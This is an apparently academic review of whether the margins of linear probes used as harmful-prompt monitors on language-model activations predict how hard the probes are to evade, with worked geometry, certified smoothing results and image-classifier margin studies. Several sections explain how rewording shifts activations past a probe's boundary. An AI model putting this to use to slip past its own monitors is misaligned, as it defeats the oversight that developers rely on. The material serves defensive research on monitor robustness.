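Suppose the average for the original prompt is *p*, and an adversary then replaces *d* tokens. With probability β^*d*, the masks hide all *d* of those positions, and the detector sees the same text as it would have seen without the change. In all other cases the detector could respond in the worst possible way. The average can therefore fall by at most 1 − β^*d*, and the smoothed detector still flags the prompt if

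*p* − (1 − β^*d*) ≥ τ

The certificate doesn't depend on how the detector works, so a developer could apply it to a linear probe. The probe's margin would then affect the certificate only through *p*, the share of masked copies that the probe still flags.

Chen and colleagues instructed language models to classify prompts and tested them on 50 harmful requests from a public benchmark. When β was 0.1, the average radius ranged from 1.0 tokens for Vicuna-7B to 2.0 for GPT-4o. A second method, which replaces tokens at random instead of hiding them, gave similar radii.

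These small radii are close to the largest that a correct detector could achieve on such short requests. The researchers estimated how many tokens someone could change in each request before it might become harmless, since flagging a harmless request would be a mistake. The average was 2.1. When they repeated each request five times to make it longer, this estimate rose to 14.6, but the certified radius for Llama-3-8B reached only about 3.9 with the same β.

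These guarantees require large compromises in the detector, starting with a very low threshold. Chen and colleagues set τ to 0.000046, so the smoothed detector flags a prompt if as few as 46 in a million masked copies look harmful. τ has to be this low because the formula, with β = 0.1, allows one replaced token to lower the average by 0.9, which leaves at most 0.1. At a threshold of 0.5, no radius above zero is possible, and at 0.1, even a radius of 1 would require certainty that the detector flags every possible copy. In their tests, the average radius was zero at both thresholds.

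A low threshold makes false alarms more likely, because a harmless prompt has to look harmless in nearly every masked version to avoid being flagged. The researchers chose τ using harmless prompts from another benchmark, and they caution that this doesn't give an independent estimate of the false positive rate on other traffic.

Hiding more tokens raises the largest radius that the formula allows, from 4 at β = 0.1 to 7 at β = 0.25, but it also hides the words that make a request harmful. For Llama-3-8B on the original requests, the average radius fell from 1.8 to 1.4. On requests repeated five times, it rose from 3.9 to 6.8, because at least one copy of the harmful part was more likely to stay readable.

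*CluCERT* reduces this loss of meaning by filling the hidden positions with synonyms and discarding copies whose meaning differs from that of the largest group. It takes a majority vote over the remaining copies and gives no answer when the vote is too close. A monitor would then have to either flag the prompt, which would raise more false alarms, or let it through. *CluCERT* also shortens the input to its most informative words before it computes the radius, so its guarantee applies to the shortened text. A change to the original prompt could alter which words the method keeps.

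None of these radii covers a full paraphrase, which may replace every word while keeping the harmful purpose. The certificates from Chen and colleagues also exclude insertions and deletions, so they do not cover adding even a single word at the start of a prompt.

The amount of computation required is a further obstacle for activation monitors. Chen and colleagues used a million copies per prompt, because only a very large sample can show that *p* is close enough to 1. With 10,000 copies, the largest radius they can certify at β = 0.1 is 3 instead of 4, even if the detector flags every copy. Each masked copy is a new text that needs its own run of the language model, so a probe certified this way loses its main advantage of needing little computation.

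## Why the direction of a probe can matter more than its margin

A probe with larger margins can be easier to evade than one with smaller margins if rewording can move activations further along its direction. Rewording can evade a monitor only if the largest fall in signed distance it can cause, called the reachable shift, is at least as large as the margin. Two accurate probes at the same layer can use different directions, and rewording may move activations far along one and hardly at all along the other.

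### A small margin that resists

Suppose each activation has two entries, and that harmful prompts produce (6, 2) and harmless ones produce (−6, −2). Rewording a harmful prompt can move its activation anywhere within an ellipse that extends 10 units either way along the first axis and 1 unit either way along the second. The first entry might mostly reflect tone, which is easy to change, and the second might reflect something closer to the request itself.

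Any change within the ellipse has the form (10*a*, *b*), where *a*² + *b*² is at most 1. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, a probe with weights (*w*₁, *w*₂) of length 1 therefore has a reachable shift of √(100*w*₁² + *w*₂²). The table compares three probes with their thresholds at zero.

| Probe | Direction of *w* | Margin | Reachable shift | Margin ÷ shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First axis | (1, 0) | 6 | 10 | 0.60 |
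| Second axis | (0, 1) | 2 | 1 | 2.00 |
| Maximum margin | (3, 1) | 6.32 | 9.49 | 0.67 |

All three probes classify every prompt correctly, so they have the same accuracy and AUROC. Only the second-axis probe, which has the smallest margin, resists rewording. Moving the harmful activation to (−4, 2) evades the other two, but the second-axis probe still gives it a score of 2.

The result depends on the threshold. Lowering the first-axis probe's threshold to −5 would raise its margin to 11, enough to resist evasion, but would leave harmless activations only one unit from the boundary.

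### Margin divided by reachable shift

The ratio in the last column of the table predicts how hard a probe is to evade better than the margin does. If the ratio is above 1, no reachable change can evade the probe. If it is 2, the ellipse would have to double in size before a reachable change could evade the probe.

This ratio is itself a margin, measured in rescaled coordinates. Dividing the first entry of every activation by 10 turns the ellipse into a circle of radius 1 and moves the harmful activation to (0.6, 2). In these coordinates, the distance from the activation to a probe's boundary equals the original margin divided by the reachable shift. Standardising activations also rescales each entry, but it divides by how much the entry varies in the dataset, not by how far an adversary can move it.

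The probe with the best ratio is therefore the maximum-margin probe in the new coordinates. It points along (0.6, 2), and the distance from its boundary to the activation is √(0.36 + 4) ≈ 2.09. In the original coordinates its weights are (0.06, 2), so it is almost the same as the second-axis probe. Its margin there is 2.18, and its reachable shift is 1.04.

With thousands of entries, a matrix *A* can describe the shape of the reachable set, here an ellipsoid. (In the example, *A* has 100 and 1 on its diagonal.) The ratio is then

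(*w*·*h* + *b* − *t*) / √(*w*ᵀ*Aw*)

and, with one activation per class and the threshold halfway between them, it is largest when *w* points along *A*⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀). This is the difference of means, with less weight on directions in which rewording can move the activation far.

Similar probes have existed for decades under other names. *A Unified Robust Classification Model* (2012) describes the minimax probability machine, which minimises the worst misclassification rate over all distributions with given class means and covariances. If the two classes have the same covariance, it uses the formula above with that covariance as *A*. *A Conjugate Property between Loss Functions and Uncertainty Sets in Classification* (2012) discusses a boundary that maximises the distance between two sets instead of two points. In the example, this means maximising the margin minus the shift. The maximum is about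 1.20, compared with 1.14 for the probe with the best ratio, and the two directions differ by less than three degrees.

A developer can also account for the reachable set during training. Xu and colleagues proved that penalizing ‖*w*‖ is equivalent to training against a limited adversary, and this equivalence extends to sets of other shapes. The penalty becomes the largest value of *w*·*δ* over the set, which for an ellipsoid is √(*w*ᵀ*Aw*). In the example, weight on the first axis is penalized ten times as much as equal weight on the second.

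### The reachable set is unknown

The ratio is only as accurate as the estimate of which activations rewording can produce. *Feature uncertainty bounding schemes for large robust nonlinear SVM classifiers* (2017) gives formulas for sets shaped like boxes, spheres and ellipsoids, but each formula requires a known bound on the set. Nobody has such a bound for the activations that prompts can produce.

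Rewording many prompts and recording how their activations move can expose a bad probe direction. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) tested an honesty direction learned from the original wording of questions in TruthfulQA, a benchmark about common misconceptions. On reworded versions of held-out questions, its AUROC was between 0.52 and 0.59 for every model, barely above chance, even though nobody had chosen the rewordings to defeat the probe.

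But ordinary rewording can't show that a direction is safe. Suppose the ellipse in the example came from a sample of ordinary paraphrases, but some unusual phrasing can move the second entry by 3 units instead of 1. The probe with the best estimated ratio then has a margin of 2.18 but a true reachable shift of about 3.0, so an adversary can evade it.

Choosing the probe with the best ratio makes this error more likely, because the calculation favours directions in which the sample happened to show little movement. With activations of 4,096 entries and a sample of 1,000 rewordings, at least 3,096 independent directions show no movement, and a probe along one of them could have an infinite estimated ratio. Adding a constant to the diagonal of *A* prevents this, but the constant is a guess about movements that the sample didn't contain.

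An experiment on language models' answers shows that the ratio of shift to margin can perform badly when the shift is poorly estimated. In *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-32B multiple-choice questions and six rewrites of each. Among 2,394 rewrites of questions that the model had originally answered correctly, 193 led to a wrong answer. They defined the margin as the gap between the scores of the correct answer and the highest-scoring wrong answer. They then used a linear approximation halfway through the network to predict how much each rewrite would reduce the margin, and divided the predicted reduction by the margin.

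The ratio predicted which answers were wrong with an AUROC of 0.683, worse than the 0.869 for the margin alone. It almost never exceeded 1, even for rewrites that did change the answer. A probe's score is exactly linear in the activation it reads, so it doesn't have this approximation error. But a developer who has to guess the shift could still make worse predictions with it than with the margin alone.

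A single ellipsoid may also be too simple, because the direction that matters can change with the context. In another test, Hu and colleagues computed the difference between one network component's outputs for the original question and for the rewrite, then added it to that component. This corrected 13 of 27 wrong answers, whereas random directions of the same size corrected none in 108 attempts. When they varied the order of the answer options, 28 of 32 harmful rewrites caused an error in only one of four orders.

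### Boundaries that tilt away from the class means

Research on image classifiers explains how probes with similar accuracy come to have such different directions. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, compare each linear classifier with the nearest-centroid classifier, which uses the difference of class means as its direction and places its boundary halfway between them. They measure vulnerability by reflecting one class mean through the linear classifier's boundary and checking how far it lands from the other mean. If the boundary passes near the midpoint between the means, this measure reduces to the angle between *w* and the difference of means.

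For balanced classes, the average margin is proportional to the cosine of this angle, so it is half its maximum at 60 degrees and zero at 90.

A boundary can tilt a long way with little loss of accuracy if it tilts along a direction in which the data hardly vary. Adding weight in that direction makes the weight vector *w* longer but barely changes the differences between scores, so most inputs stay on the same side of the boundary but closer to it. Tanay and Griffin give an example with normally distributed data that have a millionth as much variance along one direction as along another. Tilting the boundary from 9 to 81 degrees changes the classification of only 0.2% of inputs. If a boundary with zero tilt would be perpendicular to the difference between the class means, this change reduces the average margin by about 84%.

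In their experiments with support vector machines trained to distinguish handwritten 3s from 7s, the tilt depended on regularisation. The weights were about 4 degrees from the difference of means with the strongest regularisation and about 83 degrees with the weakest. An intermediate setting had the lowest test error. In an artificial task with 5% of the images replaced by noise, a hard-margin machine, which must classify every training example correctly, tilted by 87 degrees. Its average margin was about a twentieth of the largest possible because it maximised the smallest margin instead.

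Probes on activations can differ just as much. In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B conflicting instructions from the system prompt and the user, and trained three kinds of probe to predict which the model would follow. At each probe's best layer, balanced accuracy was 81% for difference of means, 92% for logistic regression, and 97% for difference of means corrected for the covariance within each class. The absolute cosine between the directions of the first and third probes averaged 0.022 across layers. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions would average about 0.012.

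Because the classes were balanced, a cosine of 0.022 means the corrected probe has about 2% of the difference-of-means probe's average margin, although the corrected probe is much more accurate. For logistic regression, the cosine of 0.069 corresponds to about 7%.

By Tanay and Griffin's measure, the corrected probe should therefore be extremely vulnerable. The geometry applies to activations as well as images, but the measure also assumes that an adversary can move the input equally far in every direction. That assumption is reasonable when the adversary can edit each pixel. The measure gives the wrong answer in the two-axis example, where the second-axis probe is 72 degrees from the difference of means and so should be the most vulnerable of the three, but is the only one that resists evasion.

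Activations may vary little along a direction on ordinary prompts because text can hardly change them in that direction, which would make a probe that relies on it hard to evade. Or ordinary prompts may just happen not to change them in that direction, while an adversary's prompts could. The variance on ordinary prompts doesn't distinguish between these possibilities.

Preprocessing can cause tilting too. Tanay and Griffin found that regularisation no longer prevented tilting once they rescaled each pixel by its variability. When they converted the weights back to the original pixels, the weight vector was about 86 degrees from the difference of means, even though the test error was 1.2%. Developers who standardise activations before training should therefore also check the probe's direction in the original coordinates.

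### Changes that keep the harmful purpose

An evasion has to stay harmful, which limits movement in some directions more than others. Shi and Ding (2019), in *Understanding and Quantifying Adversarial Examples Existence in Linear Classification*, model this with two classes that have the same normally distributed noise in every direction. They call the line between the class means the signal direction, since a long enough move along it turns a typical member of one class into a typical member of the other. They limit the total change to ε and its component along the signal direction to a smaller value, δ. For a classifier at an angle θ to the signal direction, the reachable shift is

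β cos θ + √(ε² − β²) sin θ

where β is the smaller of δ and ε cos θ.

In one of the paper's examples, each class mean is 4 units from the midpoint, the noise has a standard deviation of 1, ε is 5.7 and δ is 1.2. The paper's formulas give the following results for a classifier that points exactly along the signal direction and one that is 30 degrees off.

| Angle to the signal | Margin of the class mean | Reachable shift | Ordinary error rate | Error rate under attack |
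|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 4.00 | 1.20 | 0.003% | 0.3% |
| 30° | 3.46 | 3.83 | 0.03% | 64% |

The tilt reduces the margin by only 13% but more than triples the reachable shift, because the classifier now responds to noise directions in which the adversary can move freely. An ordinary test set of 1,000 examples would probably show no difference between the two classifiers.

The required precision increases with the number of dimensions. Shi and Ding let ε grow with the square root of the dimension, as the typical length of the noise does. The angle must then shrink faster than 1/√*d* for robustness to approach the best possible, whereas ordinary accuracy only requires that the angle shrink to zero at any rate. When a single entry carried the signal, they got close to the best robustness by keeping the ten largest weights of a trained classifier and setting the rest to zero. This failed when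 they spread the same signal evenly over all 361 entries.

Petersen and Zech (2025), in *Mathematical theory of deep learning*, prove a related result without assuming normal distributions. Suppose the true boundary between harmful and harmless activations is also flat, and its weight vector is 60 degrees from the probe's. Suppose also that a harmful activation is 5 units from the probe's boundary and 3 from the true one. Moving it just over 5 units against *w* gets it past the probe but only about 2.5 units closer to the true boundary, so it remains harmful. The probe's larger margin forces the adversary to move the activation further, but it doesn't rule out evasion.

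Neither result transfers directly to a monitor. Noise in real activations varies by direction, and harmfulness may not have a single signal direction or a flat boundary. The steering experiments of Balp-Straffon and colleagues suggest that the most accurate direction may not be the one the model's behaviour depends on. Adding the corrected probe's direction to the activations raised the share of coherent replies that followed the system prompt from 13.2% to 15.6%. Adding the average direction of four logistic-regression probes, each trained on one type of conflict, raised it to 53.0%. If the model's behaviour depends little on a direction, a rewording may be able to move the activation along it without changing what the model does.

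### When the data and the adversary measure distance differently

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar et al., 2019) describes vulnerability as a mismatch between two ways of measuring distance. It considers two normally distributed classes with means μ and −μ and the same covariance Σ. The maximum-likelihood classifier has weights Σ⁻¹μ. This classifier measures distance relative to the variation in the data, so a small move along a direction of low variance counts as a large one. The adversary's penalty for a change is *C* times its Euclidean length.

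Their theorem states that the adversary increases the loss by

tr[(*I* + (*C*Σ − *I*)⁻¹)²] − *d*

where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries and *d* is the number of dimensions. For a fixed total variance, this is smallest when the variance is the same in every direction. With two dimensions and *C* = 4, variances of 1 and 1 give an increase of about 1.6. Variances of 1.7 and 0.3 give about 35, nearly all of it from the direction with the lower variance.

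Training against the adversary replaces Σ in the classifier with a mixture of Σ and the identity matrix. A stronger adversary increases the identity matrix's share of the mixture, which turns the classifier's weights towards the difference of means.

Tanay and Griffin blame overfitting for the strongest adversarial examples and find that the right amount of regularisation prevents them in their pixel-based experiments. Ilyas and colleagues instead argue that classifiers are vulnerable because they rely on patterns that really do predict the class but are easy for an adversary to change. To test this, they made tiny changes to photographs so that a standard classifier assigned them to randomly chosen classes, and then labelled them with those classes. Nearly all the labels looked wrong to humans, but a new classifier trained on these photographs still got 63.3% of unaltered test images right,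 compared with 10% for guessing. If probes rely on patterns like these, neither more training data nor a better score on held-out prompts will remove the vulnerability.

The theorem assumes normal distributions, a shared covariance Σ and a Euclidean adversary. The last assumption is the easiest to relax. If rewording can move activations anywhere within an ellipsoid with matrix *A*, rescaling the activations turns the ellipsoid into a sphere, and the theorem applies in the new coordinates. If rewording moves activations in the same pattern as they vary within each class, *A* is a multiple of Σ, and the most accurate probe also has the best ratio. If the patterns differ, the developer has to give up some accuracy for robustness. Σ is straightforward to measure, but *A* describes the set of activations that rewording can reach, which is still unknown.

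### Predicting robustness from dimension

Another geometric predictor, which uses neither margins nor directions, is the number of dimensions filled by the images that a network confidently assigns to a class (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026, *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*). If these images fill almost the whole space, every other image must be close to one of them, so a small change should be enough to fool the network.

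To sample the images, they start from random noise and adjust it until the network gives the chosen class a probability above 90%. They then calculate the covariance of the samples and its eigenvalues λ, which are the variances along its main axes. The effective number of dimensions is

(Σλ)² / Σλ²

which equals the full number of dimensions when all the variances are equal and 1 when only one is nonzero.

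The study tested 18 networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs with 3,072 numbers each. Natural photographs of one class fill about 10 dimensions by this measure. The images that a network confidently assigned to one class filled far more. They filled about 3,060 dimensions for a standard network, which classified 95% of ordinary images correctly but none under attack. More robust networks had lower figures, but the most robust were still at about 250. The squared distance from random noise to the nearest confident image the search found was almost zero for the networks with the highest figures and about 600 for those with the lowest. On ImageNet, a standard network's confident images filled more than 130,000 of 150,528 dimensions, and those of robust networks again filled fewer.

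This is good evidence that dimension and robustness are correlated in image classifiers. It doesn't show that reducing the dimension makes a network robust, since training against attacks could cause both the lower dimension and the robustness. The correlation is also weak in places. One network with a robust accuracy of 43% still filled between about 1,400 and 3,000 dimensions, depending on the class.

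The measure doesn't help compare linear probes on activations. A linear probe flags everything on one side of a hyperplane, and that region has as many dimensions as the activation space, whatever the direction of *w*. The dimension would have to be measured over prompts, but Salvatore and colleagues leave language to future work. They expect that exponentially many gibberish sequences lead a language model to predict any given next token.

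### Probes that nearly share a direction

A defender of the margin could reply that developers often compare probes trained on the same layer and pointing in nearly the same direction. An attacker should be able to move activations about equally far along each of these directions, so the probe with the larger margin should be harder to evade.

Margins can reliably rank two probes if the angle between their directions is small enough. When the directions are φ degrees apart, the probes' reachable shifts differ by at most 2 sin(φ/2) times the length of the longest reachable move. In the two-axis example, the longest move is 10 units, so at one degree the shifts differ by at most about 0.17. The ranking is reliable there if the margins differ by much more than that.

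But the angle has to be very small. Tilting the second-axis probe 10 degrees towards the first axis leaves a cosine of 0.985 with its original direction. The margin rises from 2 to 3.0, but the reachable shift doubles from 1 to 2.0, so the ratio of margin to shift falls from 2 to 1.5. Researchers often treat directions that differ by much more than this as the same. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) retrains each probe on 200 random resamples of its data and counts the direction as stable if the average cosine with the original probe is above 0.8. A cosine of 0.8 is an angle of 37 degrees. Tilting the second-axis probe that far gives it a margin of 5.2 and a reachable shift of 6.1, so an adversary can evade it because the shift exceeds the margin.

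Two probes at the same layer with the same direction and the same false positive rate have the same boundary. They are therefore the same monitor, so margin can't be used to rank them by how hard they are to evade.

The reply is stronger when a developer ranks prompts under a single probe, because *w* is then the same for all of them. Hu and colleagues obtained an AUROC of 0.869 from the margin alone, which supports this, although their result concerns wrong answers after ordinary rewrites, not evasions of a monitor. Even with *w* fixed, the reachable shift may vary from prompt to prompt.

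## Whether margins rank inputs by robustness in image classifiers

Margins should rank inputs well by robustness under a single classifier if an adversary can move all of the inputs' activations about equally far. Image classifiers are convenient for testing this because pixels can change by tiny amounts and researchers can search for the smallest change that alters a decision. *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free* (Ngnawé, Sahoo et al., 2024) is the closest thing to a systematic test, and it compared two kinds of margin in 32 networks.

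An image's input margin is the size of the smallest change to its pixels that alters the network's decision. The main experiments measured the size of a change as the largest shift in any single pixel value. Luo and colleagues use the same concept in their 2026 review, usually measuring size by Euclidean distance. No practical method computes the exact input margin of a deep network.

An image classifier gives each class a score, called a logit, and picks the class with the highest one. The logit margin is the gap between the top two scores, and computing it takes only one run of the network.

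This gap is closely related to the margin of a linear probe. The last layer of an image classifier is linear, so a flat boundary separates each pair of classes *i* and *j* in the space of features, the activations that the last layer reads. The distance from an image's features to that boundary is

(score of *i* − score of *j*) / ‖*w*ᵢ − *w*ⱼ‖

which is the probe formula with *w*ᵢ − *w*ⱼ in place of *w*. If the weight vectors of all the classes are equally far apart, the logit margin is the distance to the nearest boundary times a constant. Real networks meet this condition only roughly, but using the exact distance instead of the logit margin made little difference to the results.

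### When a threshold separates robust images from fragile ones

A network is margin-consistent if ranking images by logit margin gives the same order as ranking them by input margin. An image is fragile at radius ε if its input margin is at most ε, and robust otherwise. Ngnawé and colleagues proved that a threshold on the logit margin can perfectly separate fragile from robust images at every radius if and only if the network is margin-consistent.

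Suppose the network is consistent. Among the fragile images in a test set, take the one with the largest input margin and use its logit margin as the threshold λ. Every other fragile image has an input margin no larger than this one's, so its logit margin is also no larger than λ. Every robust image has a larger input margin, so its logit margin is above λ. (If no image is fragile, a threshold of zero works.)

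Now suppose the network is inconsistent because image A has a smaller input margin than image B but a logit margin at least as large. Set ε equal to A's input margin, which makes A fragile and B robust. Any threshold high enough to catch A also catches B, so no threshold separates them. The proof ignores images with equal input margins because their order doesn't matter here.

For example, suppose three images have input margins of 2, 5 and 9, in steps of 1/255 of the pixel range, and logit margins of 1, 3 and 4. At a radius of 8, the first two images are fragile, and flagging every logit margin of 3 or less flags only those two. If the last two logit margins were swapped, a threshold high enough to flag the second image would also flag the third.

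The theorem concerns perfect agreement. For real networks, we need to know how close the agreement is and how many mistakes a threshold makes.

### What the 2024 test found

Ngnawé and colleagues used 19 networks for CIFAR-10 and 13 for CIFAR-100, a similar set of photographs with 100 classes instead of 10. Most of the networks came from RobustBench, a public collection of robust image classifiers. All had undergone adversarial training, in which a network learns from images altered to mislead it.

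For each of 10,000 test images, the researchers searched for the nearest image that the network classified differently, and used the distance as their estimate of the input margin. The search can miss a closer image, so the estimate is an upper limit. To check the estimates, they calculated the share of images that were correctly classified and had estimated margins above 8/255. They compared this share with robust accuracy, the share still classified correctly after a standard set of attacks limited to changes of that size. The two figures differed by 1.3 percentage points on average for CIFAR-10 and 0.5 for CIFAR-100. This supports the estimates overall, though errors on individual images could cancel out.

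Kendall's tau, the rank correlation between the two margins, ranged from 0.28 to 0.85 across the networks, and all but two reached at least 0.68. If there are no ties, the two margins order 64% of image pairs the same way at a tau of 0.28, and 92.5% at 0.85. The table shows six of the networks, with fragility defined at a radius of 8/255.

| Network | Tau | AUROC for finding fragile images | Robust images flagged when 95% of fragile ones are caught | Robust accuracy |
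|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMA (CIFAR-10) | 0.28 | 67% | 83% | 41% |
| DyART (CIFAR-10) | 0.43 | 83% | 83% | 64% |
| MART (CIFAR-10) | 0.68 | 93% | 30% | 39% |
| Most robust on CIFAR-10 | 0.73 | 97% | 18% | 68% |
| Least robust on CIFAR-100 | 0.83 | 97% | 18% | 19% |
| Helper-based training (CIFAR-100) | 0.85 | 98% | 12% | 29% |

AUROC can be high even when tau is moderate, because AUROC compares only pairs with one fragile and one robust image. Tau also compares pairs in which both images are fragile or both are robust, including many whose input margins are almost equal.

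The result also held with another way of measuring changes and on larger photographs. With changes measured by Euclidean length, tau ranged from 0.66 to 0.80 across ten CIFAR-10 networks. On 1,000 ImageNet images, it ranged from 0.63 to 0.78 across five networks.

Later work gives partial support. *Augmentation-Guided Adversarial Training via Local Stability-Based Sample Selection* (2026) describes the logit margin as a common way to choose images for adversarial training, though it proposes local stability instead. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) examined 84 trained image classifiers. Among images with similar logit margins, how far the logits moved under perturbation separated correct from incorrect decisions with an AUROC of only 0.515. In convolutional networks, that distance was also almost uncorrelated with the margin, so the images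 whose class flipped were mostly those with small margins. But the study predicted mistakes on ordinary images, which is an easier test for the margin than a search for the most damaging change.

*Margin-Consistent Deep Subtyping of Invasive Lung Adenocarcinoma via Perturbation Fidelity* (Sabouri Rad, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports a tau of 0.88 in training and 0.64 in validation for a classifier of lung tissue slides. These figures compare the logits with the features rather than with input margins, so they are not a replication. Some agreement is also built in, because the distance to a boundary in feature space is calculated from the logits.

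### The two exceptions

The networks with the lowest tau were trained with MMA and DyART, two methods that act directly on input margins. MMA (Ding, Sharma and colleagues, 2018, *MMA Training*) is designed to maximize each image's distance from the boundary, up to a set limit. For each correctly classified image, it searches for the nearest point on the boundary and trains the network to classify that point correctly, which pushes the boundary away from the image.

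Xu, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring and Exploiting Decision Boundary Dynamics for Adversarial Robustness*, found that one step of ordinary adversarial training moved the decision boundary closer to about 29% of the most vulnerable images. Their training method, DyART, therefore adds a penalty that falls exponentially as an image's input margin grows, so enlarging the smallest margins reduces the penalty most.

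A margin may become a less useful measure once it is a training target. If a developer selects or trains probes for large margins, the probes might reach them without becoming much harder to evade. The two exceptions only partly fit this explanation, because the methods targeted the input margin, but it was the logit margin that stopped being a useful measure.

This could happen because the logit margin depends on slope as well as distance. The gap between the top two scores falls to zero along the straight line from an image to the nearest boundary point, so the logit margin is the input margin multiplied by the average slope along that line. Training that lengthens the line without controlling the slope may leave some images far from the boundary on a gentle slope and others close to it on a steep one. Ding and colleagues found that training only at the boundary made the loss very flat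 around the images, which also made the nearest boundary point harder to find. To make the loss steeper, they added an ordinary loss on unaltered images. Xu, Sun and colleagues warn that a larger logit margin doesn't necessarily mean a larger input margin.

Network size and extra training data probably don't explain DyART's result. Another CIFAR-10 network with the same architecture, also trained with generated images, had a tau of 0.74.

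Results from other networks are evidence against the idea that targeting margins during training lowers tau. An MMA network trained for Euclidean changes had a tau of 0.66, the lowest of its group but not far below the rest. Helper-based adversarial training, which is designed to reduce excessive margins, produced one of the two highest values in the main experiment. Two exceptions among 32 networks can't establish a general rule, particularly as nobody trained the same network with and without a margin target with everything else fixed.

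The features of the two weak networks still contained much of the information about input margins that their logit margins lacked. Ngnawé and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict an image's estimated input margin, which they called a pseudo-margin, from its features, using 5,000 training images, a fifth of them for validation. Replacing the logit margin with the pseudo-margin raised tau from 0.28 to 0.57 and AUROC from 67% to 88% for the MMA network, and tau from 0.43 to 0.62 and AUROC from 83% to 94% for the DyART network. Both pseudo-margins still ranked images less well than the plain logit margins of the other 30 networks. Training the predictor also required a search for the nearest boundary point for each of the 5,000 images, so this approach loses part of the margin's main advantage, that it can be computed without an attack.

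### Margins as training targets

Training for larger margins can make a network more robust, but the outcome depends on the method. GAIRAT and MAIL give more weight to training images near the boundary. They measure closeness by the number of attack steps needed to change the decision or by the gap between class probabilities. In *One-vs-the-Rest Loss to Focus on Important Samples in Adversarial Training* (2022), Kanai, Yamaguchi and colleagues tested both methods, along with MMA and MART. Most of the resulting networks resisted a common attack better than networks with plain adversarial training, but all did worse against a stronger set of attacks.

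Kanai and colleagues traced this to logit margins. The weighted methods did not enlarge the margins of images near the boundary, and they shrank the margins of easy images by giving those images less weight. The researchers then replaced the loss on low-margin images with one that penalises small logit margins more heavily. In a simplified model of training, they proved that this loss eventually produces logit margins twice as large as the usual loss does, however heavily the usual loss is weighted. In experiments, it made networks more robust than plain adversarial training.

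Xu, Sun and colleagues compared several of these methods on CIFAR-10 with changes of up to 8/255. Robust accuracy was 53.2% for plain adversarial training, 38.2% for GAIRAT, 44.0% for MMA and 54.7% for DyART. DyART improved robustness slightly over plain adversarial training, but a network trained with it had one of the least informative logit margins in the 2024 test, so a method can make a network more robust while making it harder to tell which images are fragile.

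It also matters whether the smallest margin or the average margin improves. *Understanding Adversarial Robustness* (Wu and Yu, 2019) found evidence that ordinary training of deep networks raises the smallest margin but lowers the average one, which hurts robustness. Adding a term that rewards a large average margin made the networks more robust.

### Why the two margins usually agree

Ngnawé and colleagues suggest that consistency arises when the part of the network that computes the features roughly preserves distances. If every distance in feature space is the same multiple of the corresponding distance between images, the nearest boundary point to an image maps to the nearest boundary point to its features. The two margins then differ only by that multiple, so they rank images identically. The network needs to preserve distances only in the directions that lead to the boundary.

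The multiple has to be about the same for every image. If the features move twice as far per unit of pixel change around one image as around another, the two images will have different input margins even when their feature margins are equal.

In support of this explanation, the researchers measured how far the features moved between each image and its nearest differently classified neighbour. This distance correlated with both the input margin and the logit margin, which fits the explanation but doesn't rule out others.

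A small Lipschitz constant doesn't guarantee that logit margins rank images in the same order as input margins. Suppose the logit margin can change by at most 100 per unit of change in the image. An image with an input margin of 0.02 then has a logit margin of at most 2, and one with an input margin of 0.04 has a logit margin of at most 4. The first could still have a logit margin of 1.9 and the second 0.5, which reverses their order. A reliable ranking requires the logit margin to change at similar rates across images, and the constant only limits the maximum rate. *Margin and Consistency Supervision for Calibrated and Robust Vision Models* (2026) accounts for differences between images by using a local Lipschitz constant for each. The certified radius then depends on the ratio of an image's logit margin to its local constant, so the logit margin alone may give the wrong order.

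Very long training could also weaken the ranking. When training continues long after the network fits every example, the features of each class tend to shrink towards a single point, an effect called neural collapse. If the collapse were complete, all images of a class would have the same logit margin, whatever their input margins. Ngnawé and colleagues point out that real networks don't collapse completely, and think the remaining differences contain the information about robustness. Sabouri Rad and colleagues treated collapse as a threat to their tissue classifier and added a loss that organises features by class to counter it.

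### Ranking images is not ranking networks

Across the 32 networks, tau was unrelated to robust accuracy. The least robust network in the table had a tau of 0.83, and DyART, the third most robust of the CIFAR-10 networks, had the second-lowest tau of all. So even if a network is fragile on most images, its logit margins can still be used to identify the few that are robust.

Logit margins also have different scales in different networks. Catching 95% of fragile images required a logit-margin threshold of 1.20 in one CIFAR-10 network and 11.04 in another. An image with a logit margin of 5 would be classified as robust in the first network and as fragile in the second.

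Measuring robustness on a small sample of images can make margins comparable across networks. Ngnawé and colleagues estimated input margins for 500 images per network, chose the logit-margin threshold that best reproduced robust accuracy on that sample, and applied it to the whole test set. This gave accurate estimates of overall robust accuracy for the strongly consistent networks. In most cases, 300 images were enough to bring the average error below two percentage points. The estimates were poor for MMA and DyART. Even where the estimates were accurate, comparing networks required attacking each one directly on some images.

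Comparing stages of a single network's training is also risky. Mickisch, Assion et al. (2020), in *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks*, estimated input margins after each pass through the training data. Under ordinary training, the average margin on both training and test images jumped after the first pass, then declined as accuracy improved. Adversarial training greatly reduced the decline. The usual training loss rewards larger logit margins, so the logit and input margins can move in opposite directions as training continues.

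### A margin that allows changes at every layer

A probe's margin considers a change at one layer only. Wei and Ma (2021), in *Improved Sample Complexities for Deep Networks and Robust Classification via an All-Layer Margin*, proposed a margin that allows changes at all layers at once. Write *h*ᵢ for the output of layer *i*, which applies the function *f*ᵢ. The altered network computes

*h*ᵢ = *f*ᵢ(*h*ᵢ₋₁) + δᵢ‖*h*ᵢ₋₁‖

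at each layer in turn, starting from the input. The all-layer margin is the smallest value of √(‖δ₁‖² + … + ‖δₖ‖²) that makes the network misclassify the input. Multiplying each δᵢ by the length of the previous layer's output keeps layers with large activations from dominating the total.

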